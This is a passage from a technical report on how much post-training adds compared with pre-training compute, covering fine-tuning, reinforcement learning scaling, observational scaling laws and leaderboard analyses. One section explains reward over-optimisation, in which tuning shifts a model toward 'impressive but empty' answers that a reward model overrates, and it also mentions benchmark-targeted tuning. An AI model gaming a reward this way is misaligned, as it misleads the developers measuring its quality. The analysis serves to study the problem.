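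The averages make the split look clearer than it is. For Falcon, the small base model combined with the large model's tuning was less accurate than the small tuned model, with values of −239% and −153% on the two sets of prompts. The published average of 31% matches the separate results only if these two values count as zero. Otherwise the average is about −35%. Also, "fine-tuning scale" means the size of the tuned model, not the amount of tuning. A 70B model may learn a better way of answering because it knows more, in which case its tuning effect already includes some of the benefit of larger pre-training.

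### Thirteen trained numbers

If tuning mostly brings out what a model can already do, a very small change to the model might be enough. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, took this to an extreme. They left all the original weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct frozen and changed each weight matrix W only through a short list of trained numbers v₁ to v_u:

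W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions in the original matrix, and each P is a fixed random matrix. Sharing the same list across all layers cut the total to 13 numbers, or 26 bytes.

Reinforcement learning on GSM8K's training problems raised the model's score from 76% to 91% when training these 13 numbers, and to 95% when training 120. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% with 13 and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that the two methods require the model to store different amounts of information. In supervised fine-tuning, the model has to fit every detail of a worked solution's wording, including many that don't affect whether the solution is correct. In reinforcement learning, the model's four attempts at each problem are marked right or wrong, which provides at most four bits of useful information per problem.

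Twenty-six bytes are too few to store the ability to do arithmetic, so that ability must have been almost entirely in the frozen weights, and training made the model use it more often. Morris and colleagues similarly theorize that the model already had the knowledge and only its style had to change, perhaps towards longer answers.

Alibaba had already instruction-tuned the starting model, and that tuning may have taught it much of the maths, so this result doesn't show that pre-training supplied the ability. The experiment measures what a little reinforcement learning adds to a tuned assistant, so we can't use it to work out how large a base model would have to be to match one.

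The size of the gain also depends on the set-up. In a second comparison in the same paper, the model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before fine-tuning, and training 13 parameters raises this to 91.8%. Much of the earlier 15-point gain may therefore come from adapting to one prompt and answer format. Harder tests left more room for improvement, and training 13 parameters raised the average over six maths benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion.

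Qwen2.5-7B-Math, which judging by its name is not instruction-tuned, needed a larger change. Training 196 parameters gave it 29% of the full gain, compared with 87% for the instruction-tuned model. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems.

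*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared a true base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, before and after reinforcement learning on maths, using 16 answers to each of 240 questions. A language model sorted the answers by method. After training, the average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which suggests that training selected among methods the model already had. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method absent from the base model's 16 answers. These methods need not be new to the model, because one that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 samples 44% of the time.

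### How far reinforcement learning keeps paying

Reinforcement learning needs no written answers, so compute limits it more than data does. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring its returns, mostly with an 8B model on maths problems. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate R:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

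R₀ is the pass rate at the start, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B near 2, about the value for their best recipe, going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes nine times the compute, and another ninefold increase can add at most the remaining 10%.

For their longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the pass rate up to 100,000 GPU-hours. This extrapolation is much shorter than those in the 2021 maths forecasts, and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems.

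The ceiling, A, depends on the training recipe. Calculating the model's final layer with greater numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61 in one early version, much more than the ±0.02 variation between repeat runs. Allowing longer answers slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. Many other refinements mainly changed how quickly the model approached the ceiling.

The gains also depend on the base model. Llama-4 Scout, a larger model that uses only part of its network for each token, outperformed the 8B model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. In Shen and colleagues' chess models, lower pre-training loss went with a higher score after reinforcement learning, and the rank correlation strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99 as they used more reinforcement learning compute. Checkpoints of a 1B language model trained on between 10 and 200 billion tokens, mostly of maths text,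 showed the same pattern. Loss is a good predictor here because the models in each experiment were trained on the same kind of data.

Short training runs cannot show where scores will level off. Cheng and colleagues found that the S-shaped curve and a straight line, both relating score to the logarithm of compute, fitted the first 200 steps of training almost perfectly. When they continued to 350 steps, nearly twice the compute, the scores of the model trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while those of the model trained on maths and code flattened as the S-shaped curve predicted. Forecasts for programming and planning tests were less reliable than those for maths.

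Ord's essay *How well does RL scale* argues that most of the gains come from letting models think for longer, with only a modest improvement at a fixed answer length. *Budget Internalization* (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer. On competition maths, the trained model beat its starting model by 41.3 points at that limit. With 64,000 tokens allowed, it scored 22.3 points lower than the starting model, which kept improving with more thinking while the trained model had learned to finish early. The same training would therefore have a large CEG at the 8,000-token limit and a CEG below 1 at the 64,000-token limit.

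### When the reward rises and quality falls

Gains can also stop because a reward model only estimates what people want, and some of its estimates are wrong. Light tuning mostly shifts the language model towards answers that are really better. Stronger tuning shifts it towards the answers with the highest scores, which increasingly include answers that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation.

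The formula for ideal RLHF shows how it happens. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are good, and the reward model scores them 5. One answer in 1,000 looks impressive but is empty, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 10, though people would reject it. The rest are useless and score 0. A smaller β in the formula means a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model.

| Strength of tuning | Good answers | Impressive but empty answers | Average reward |
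|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| β = 2 | 54% | 7% | 3.3 |
| β = 1 | 39% | 58% | 7.8 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 10.0 |

The average reward rises at every step, but the share of good answers peaks and then falls sharply, so a developer who watched only the reward would not know to stop. Cobbe and colleagues saw a mild version of this when accuracy fell once their verifier chose from more than about 400 solutions.

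Rewards based on checkable answers are harder to exploit, since a program can confirm that a number is correct. But they cover only the problems in the training set and what the program checks. In some of Khatri and colleagues' runs with small batches, the pass rate on held-out training problems kept rising while scores on other benchmarks stagnated. The chess models became more confident in wrong moves on some hard puzzles, though on others they learned correct moves that had been rare.

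Reusing the same problems too often has a similar effect. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, held the total amount of training constant and varied how often each maths problem appeared. Up to 25 repetitions did no significant harm, but 100 led to overfitting.

### Larger models gain more on some tasks and less on others

The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) stays constant across model sizes if tuning adds the same number of points at every size and the base model's scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute. The CEG grows with model size if larger models gain more points from tuning, and shrinks if they gain fewer.

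Raghavendra and colleagues found that the 70B Llama models improved faster than the small ones as the number of examples grew. Tan and colleagues found a similar advantage for reinforcement learning on maths, using Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They modelled the share of problems a model got wrong, L, as

log L = −k(N)·log C + E(N), with k(N) = K_max/(1 + N₀/N)

N is the number of parameters, C is compute, E(N) sets the starting level, and K_max and N₀ are fitted constants. The learning rate k rises with model size but levels off towards K_max, and extra size helped little beyond 32 billion parameters. With a small compute budget, the 32B model did better than the 72B one because each of its training steps used less compute. Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters followed a curve of the same form.

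The gains from fine-tuning also depend on the difficulty of the test. Morris and colleagues list scores for two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models before and after full reinforcement learning on maths.

| Test | 3B model | Gain | 7B model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.0% to 87.0% | 11.0 | 88.2% to 91.7% | 3.5 |
| MATH (500 problems) | 55.0% to 69.0% | 14.0 | 64.6% to 78.2% | 13.6 |
| AMC 2023 | 23.4% to 52.2% | 28.8 | 30.0% to 62.5% | 32.5 |
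| AIME 2024 | 2.1% to 15.0% | 12.9 | 3.3% to 20.0% | 16.7 |

The larger model gained much less on GSM8K, where it had little room to improve, and slightly more on the two competitions. The competition sets have only 30 to 40 problems, so a 4-point lead amounts to one or two problems. The safest reading is that gains shrink as models grow on tests where the larger model already scores near the maximum.

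Tuning a model on one subject can make it worse at others. Models that Tan and colleagues trained on maths improved only slightly at programming and science, and the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles. Cheng and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on 40,000 maths solutions lowered an instruction-tuned Gemma model's scores in every other area they tested. The solutions came from a Qwen model, and the same data lowered a Qwen base model's scores less.

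### What post-training costs now

Fine-tuning InstructGPT took less than 2% of the compute used for pre-training, but some later models have used a larger share. DeepSeek spent 100,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, which it trained without supervised fine-tuning first. Khatri and colleagues put this at 3.75% of the pre-training compute. They also report that OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok-3 and Grok-4. If o1's share was similar to R1-Zero's and o3 used a similar base model, a tenfold increase would bring o3's share to more than a third of pre-training compute. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to check this.

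Epoch AI reports that OpenAI focused on scaling post-training for GPT-5 because it brought better marginal returns. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, seems to have gone further. According to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the company Digital Applied, Cursor disclosed that reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model took more compute than pre-training the base model. Digital Applied concludes that this is now true of frontier developers in general, but one specialised coding model is too little evidence for that.

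Reinforcement learning's share of FLOP understates its share of the cost, because it spends much of its time generating answers, which uses processors less efficiently. Epoch AI's cost estimates assume that processors reach 5–20% of peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15–35% in pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. At the midpoints of these ranges, a reinforcement learning run with 10% of the FLOP of pre-training would cost about 20% as much.

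It is unclear how far the share should rise. The best share for reinforcement learning grows with the budget in the scaling law that Shen and colleagues fitted to chess, from about 20% of compute for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for one with 680 million. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) studies a much simpler network mathematically and finds that the best share first rises with the budget and then falls, while pre-training always receives the most compute. Both results come from systems far smaller than commercial models.

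The higher cost changes what a CEG means for a developer's budget. The usual definition counts only pre-training compute. If post-training takes a fraction s of the pre-training compute, the gain per unit of total compute is

CEG/(1 + s)

For InstructGPT, s was under 0.02, too small to matter in practice. If post-training takes as much compute as pre-training, s is 1 and the factor halves. A CEG of 10 becomes 5, so post-training is still a good investment. But the factors of 1.2 to 1.4 for the tuned LLaMA models would fall to between 0.6 and 0.7, and on those benchmarks the developer would do better to spend the money on a larger base model.

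## Comparisons across released models

Controlled experiments on tuning each cover only a few model sizes because every extra size is expensive to train. Researchers can instead download hundreds of released models, whose pre-training compute spans several orders of magnitude, and pay only for testing. But developers change the training data, architecture and tuning along with the size, so a difference between two released models rarely has a single cause.

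### A common scale for different model families

A single curve of score against compute fits released models poorly because some model families score much higher than others with the same compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) assumes that all families draw on the same few underlying capabilities and differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities.

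They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, maths, programming and similar skills. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that vary most from model to model. One sum, roughly an overall average, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Two more, which emphasise maths and programming, brought the total to about 97%, so three numbers describe a model almost as well as all eight scores.

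Two equations then link compute to the accuracy A on a new task:

S = θ_f·log C + ν_f

log(A/(1 − A)) = β·S + α

S stands for the three capability numbers and C for pre-training compute. The constants θ_f and ν_f differ between families, while β and α are the same for all. Within most families, the main capability number rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

Ruan and colleagues express the result as the compute a Llama-2 model would need to do equally well on the task. Suppose the right-hand side of the second equation rises by 1.2 for each tenfold increase in a Llama-2 model's compute, and another model's value is 0.6 higher than Llama-2 7B's. That model is equivalent to a Llama-2 model with 10^(0.6/1.2), or about 3.2, times the compute of Llama-2 7B. The calculation resembles a compute-equivalent gain (CEG), but it covers every difference between the two model families, including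 their training text.

To test the method, the team fitted the equations to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. The predictions were much better than those based on compute alone, even for tasks such as unscrambling words, an ability that earlier researchers thought appeared suddenly at a certain scale. The team also published forecasts in May 2024, and these held up well when it checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B.

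### What the common scale says about prompting

The study also covers two "post-training techniques", but neither changes the model's weights. The first is chain-of-thought prompting with eight worked solutions in the prompt, which this report classes as prompting. The second is self-consistency, or majority voting, over five solutions, which it classes as sampling. For each, Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to GSM8K scores with the technique and another to scores without it, leaving GSM8K out of the capability measure.

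Curves fitted to the weaker models predicted the stronger models' scores in both cases. The benefit of chain-of-thought prompting grew strongly with capability, while the benefit of self-consistency grew much less. A CEG measured on small models would therefore understate the value of chain-of-thought prompting for large ones. Models with strong general knowledge and programming scores also gained more from chain-of-thought prompting than expected from their common-sense scores.

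The team analysed instruction-tuned models separately to predict scores on two collections of agent tasks. They used ordinary benchmark scores to predict the best models' results from those of weaker ones, and programming ability mattered most. The predictions were accurate, which is encouraging for forecasts of agent performance, but the team tested them only on GPT-4 and Claude 2 for one collection and on GPT-4 alone for the other. All the models in this analysis were tuned or proprietary, so it cannot show how a base model would do on the same tasks.

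The method also relies on benchmark scores to measure capability. If a developer adds exam-style questions to the pre-training text and the scores rise, the model moves up the common scale as though it had been trained with more compute.

### Training for the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much "training on the test task" matters. The term means using knowledge of a benchmark when choosing training data, without training on the test questions themselves. Qwen and one version of OLMo had instruction data in their pre-training text, and the developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their text to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mixture of text partly by its effect on benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat all of these practices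 as legitimate, or at least unavoidable.

Reports of these practices became common in late 2023, so the team divided 56 base models into those trained before and after November 2023. They fitted

A = α·max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C is pre-training compute and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. Scores stay at the level of guessing until log C reaches c and then rise in a straight line. The constant θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

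That lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The team then fine-tuned every model on the same data, which was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. Older models improved far more than newer ones, and the lead disappeared.

Changing the question format had a similar effect. The team compared two of the formats that Held and colleagues tried: choosing a letter from listed options and scoring each answer as a continuation. The table gives the difference between newer and older models at equal compute.

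| Test | Answer scored as a continuation | Options listed | Options listed, after the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | under 1 point | 7 points | under 1 point |
| ARC (science questions) | under 1 point | 12 points | about 1 point |
| HellaSwag | about 1 point | 11 points | about 1 point |

Differences of about a point or less were not statistically significant. Newer models led only when they had to choose from a list of answers, so their lead on these tests doesn't necessarily mean they knew more. Leaked test questions are also unlikely to explain the lead, because a model that had memorised the answers should have done well without the list too.

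The team also reproduced the lead by fine-tuning older models on the task data. These models scored 9 points higher than untouched copies on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' natural lead. Further fine-tuning of both groups removed the difference. Newer pre-training may still have been better in some respects, since three passes over 600,000 maths problems is heavy training that could have hidden smaller differences between base models.

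Before fine-tuning, the older models' MMLU scores began to rise above guessing at about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, the scores began to rise at 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP, about 23 times less compute. Comparing tuned and untuned models in this range could therefore give a CEG of more than 20, much of which would reflect practice with the multiple-choice format.

Fine-tuning also made the relationship between compute and MMLU scores clearer. A linear fit to log compute explained 63% of the variation in the older models' scores before fine-tuning and 95% afterwards. Before fine-tuning, Pythia models of every size scored near chance, which suggested that making them larger brought no benefit. Afterwards, they followed much the same trend as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. Pre-training had given the larger Pythia models more ability, but it did not show in their scores until they had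 learned the benchmark's format.

Models trained with equal compute can differ in size, however. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B. The two models took similar amounts of pre-training compute because Meta trained the smaller one on far more text. Comparing them by parameter count would give the newer model a nearly ninefold advantage that had little to do with tuning.

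### The best score attainable with a given budget

Identical fine-tuning makes base models easier to compare, but developers want to know how well a model could perform with the best tuning available. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates this from about 5,000 public leaderboard results and tests of about 2,400 further open models. Most of the leaderboard results come from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran six benchmarks on models that users submitted. The analysis plots each post-trained model's score against its base model's pre-training compute.

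The highest score at each level of compute would be a poor guide to what is attainable. One model built on Llama-3.2-1B scored 83% on a set of hard reasoning tasks, while the next best model from the same base scored 36%. The top model's name includes "Benchmaxx", slang for tuning a model to do well on benchmarks. The highest score also tends to rise simply because more people have tuned a base model.

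Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate the 98th percentile, the score that only 2% of models at that compute exceed. If q is the height of the curve and y is a model's score, the model adds

0.98·(y − q) if y is above q

0.02·(q − y) if y is below q

to the total that the fit minimises. Raising the curve slightly reduces the cost of each model above it by 49 times as much as it increases the cost of each model below. The two effects balance when there are 49 models below the curve for each one above, which is the 98th percentile. The study uses a slightly smoothed version of this rule.

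The curve itself is a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute:

q = y₀ + L·σ(a + b·log₁₀C)

Here σ is the logistic function, y₀ is the lowest level, L is the height of the rise, and a and b set its position and steepness. The fit keeps b at zero or above, so the curve never falls. A more flexible rising curve did not predict later models any better.

The table gives the attainable scores at 10^24 FLOP, roughly the compute for a 70B model trained on 2.4 trillion tokens. An unsigned reanalysis of the published data, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities — reproduction*, reproduced the six values to within 0.05 points.

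| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score | Gap between base models and the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Instructions that a program can check | 82.8% | large |
| BBH | Hard reasoning tasks of many kinds | 70.0% | small |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 56.3% | small |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems in MATH | 53.9% | large |
| MuSR | Reasoning over long stories | 53.5% | small |
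| GPQA | Very hard science questions | 42.4% | small |

The last column only ranks the gaps, because the study plots them without giving their values. Post-training helped most with following instructions and competition maths, across the whole range of compute. It helped much less on the other four tests. The LLaMA models had shown the same pattern on a small scale, with tuning hardly changing their MMLU scores.

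### A steady boundary above uneven base models

Base models often scored lower than others trained with less compute. From one level of compute to the next, the base score fell in 27% to 36% of cases, depending on the benchmark, while the boundary for post-trained models fell in 5% or 6%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that compute predicts what a model can achieve after post-training much more reliably than it predicts the base model's score.

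In a separate analysis by parameter count, larger base models did not clearly outperform smaller ones on MuSR, but larger post-trained models did. This resembles the Pythia result. On such a test, the base model's flat curve would inflate the CEG of tuning, even though scale contributed to the tuned score.

The boundary is steadier than the base models' scores partly because it is a percentile of many models' scores, which varies less than the single score each base model contributes. The leaderboard had more than 600 models built on Llama-3 8B alone.

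Selection also widens the gap. Suppose tuning has no effect on average, and the tuned versions of a base model are normally distributed around its score with a standard deviation of 3 points. The 98th percentile would still be about 6 points above the base model. The gap therefore reflects the best recipes and overstates what a typical one achieved.

The horizontal axis also omits some compute, since it counts only the base model's pre-training, not the post-training or the training of any stronger model that wrote the examples. When a small model is tuned on a stronger model's solutions, the boundary attributes the whole score to the small model's pre-training budget.

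The study's gaps also cannot be converted directly into CEGs. A gap is the difference in score between two curves at the same compute, while a CEG requires knowing how much more compute a base model needs to reach the tuned model's score. When the base score falls in about three out of ten steps up in compute, a given score may correspond to several amounts of compute, or to none in the observed range.

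### How the boundary moved over time

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the boundary lasts by dividing the leaderboard into four periods up to March 2025, fitting the curve to each period and checking it against the next. The boundary held for MMLU-Pro, BBH, GPQA and MuSR. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, newer models exceeded it too often. By the *reproduction*'s figures, about 4.5% of later models were above the earlier boundary on these two tests, instead of the intended 2%. Post-training also helped most on these two tests.

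Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models had no lead on GSM8K after identical fine-tuning, which seems to conflict with the drift on maths. Their method held tuning constant, while the leaderboard scores also reflected improvements in tuning. Both results would follow if progress on maths came mostly from better post-training, or from adding similar data to pre-training. This is only a plausible explanation, because the studies also cover different models and periods.

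Leaked test questions could produce the same drift. Zhang and colleagues tested for this with the 2025 AIME, an American maths competition. Only models released after the competition could have trained on its problems, so the team checked whether those models did better on the AIME than their scores on 500 older MATH problems would predict. The difference across 90 models was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

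This is only weakly reassuring, because the estimated difference was large. The *reproduction* estimates it at 0.58 on the logistic scale, enough to raise a predicted score from 50% to 64%. The test included too few models to rule out an effect of that size, and newer models may also have improved at competition problems without seeing the answers.

### Whether larger models still have an advantage

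The same data are relevant to a dispute about the value of scale. In her 2025 essay *On the slow death of scaling*, Sara Hooker argued that model size is becoming a less reliable predictor of ability, and that larger models are not reliably better on open benchmarks. Part of her evidence was that many large models on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard scored below the best small ones.

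Zhang and colleagues repeated her analysis and found that the answer depends on the benchmark. Most tests on the first leaderboard had become too easy. The researchers divided that leaderboard into four periods, and by the third, only MMLU still showed a clear gain from compute. On the leaderboard's second version, many large models scored below the best small ones at maths, but far fewer did on MMLU-Pro.

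A fitted statistical model also predicts the attainable score from a language model's size and date. Its size coefficient measures how strongly the attainable score rises with parameter count, and zero means larger models have no advantage. In the table, "small" means 13 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Small model, earliest date | Small model, latest date | Size coefficient, earliest | Size coefficient, latest |
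|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 3% | 94% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% | 0.00 | 0.47 |

By the end of the period, a 13B model could therefore approach a perfect score on hard maths problems but score only about half on a broad test of knowledge. Kirstain and colleagues' experiments with T5 suggest a reason, because those models learned methods from labelled examples but few new facts. Small models may also have improved because developers trained them on more text, and this analysis by size does not control for the amount of text.

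Hooker's observation is correct for tests on which small models already score near the maximum, because a larger model has little room to score higher. However, the size coefficient rose on both benchmarks, so model size affected the attainable score more at the end of the period than at the beginning. Zhang and colleagues conclude that post-training has not removed the advantage of larger base models on knowledge-heavy tests.

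These scores come from open models, most of them far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Among frontier models, including closed ones, the same study found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, rose clearly with training compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and mock AIME papers did not. Heavy reinforcement learning on maths or scores close to the maximum could explain the difference.

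### OpenAI's releases as a natural experiment

Comparing OpenAI's models from 2024 and 2025 with each other avoids differences between developers. GPT-4.5 mainly scaled up pre-training, while o1, o3 and GPT-5 relied more on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. If GPT-5 matches or beats GPT-4.5 on a task, OpenAI gained more there from changing its methods than from scaling up pre-training.

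That would be evidence about how to divide a budget, but not about how large a base model must be to match a tuned one, because GPT-4.5 was itself instruction-tuned. Epoch AI's factor of 10 for reasoning models has the same limitation.

OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, so outsiders cannot calculate the factor precisely. GPT-5 was also released later, so OpenAI had time to improve its data and methods. Such improvements can matter even when compute stays the same, as shown by how the maths boundary on the open leaderboard moved between successive three-month periods.

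Longer thinking also confounds the comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, as it did in Epoch AI's comparison of two Claude models. A fair test would limit both models to the same computation per answer and include tasks such as personal writing as well as maths.

### Causes that change together

Newer released models tend to be pre-trained with more compute, cleaner text and more exam-style data, and also to receive heavier post-training. A statistical adjustment can separate the effects of these changes only if some models have one change without the others. Comparing a tuned model with its own base model holds pre-training constant, but the base model may already have learned part of what tuning teaches. Adjusting for compute cannot correct for this, and developers rarely publish the training text needed to measure it.

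The direction of the error depends on which models a researcher compares. Suppose a newer base model has ten times the compute of an older one and scores 40 points higher on GSM8K. If 19 of those points come from exposure to similar problems, as the average lead at equal compute suggests, only 21 come from compute. A tuning method that adds 20 points would have a true CEG of 10^(20/21), or about 9. A researcher who attributed all 40 points to compute would calculate 10^(20/40), or about 3.

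The comparison instead overstates the benefit of tuning when the base model is old and was never trained on the test format. Part of the 20-point gain then comes from learning how to answer that kind of question, and the same tuning would add much less to a newer base model that had learned this during pre-training.
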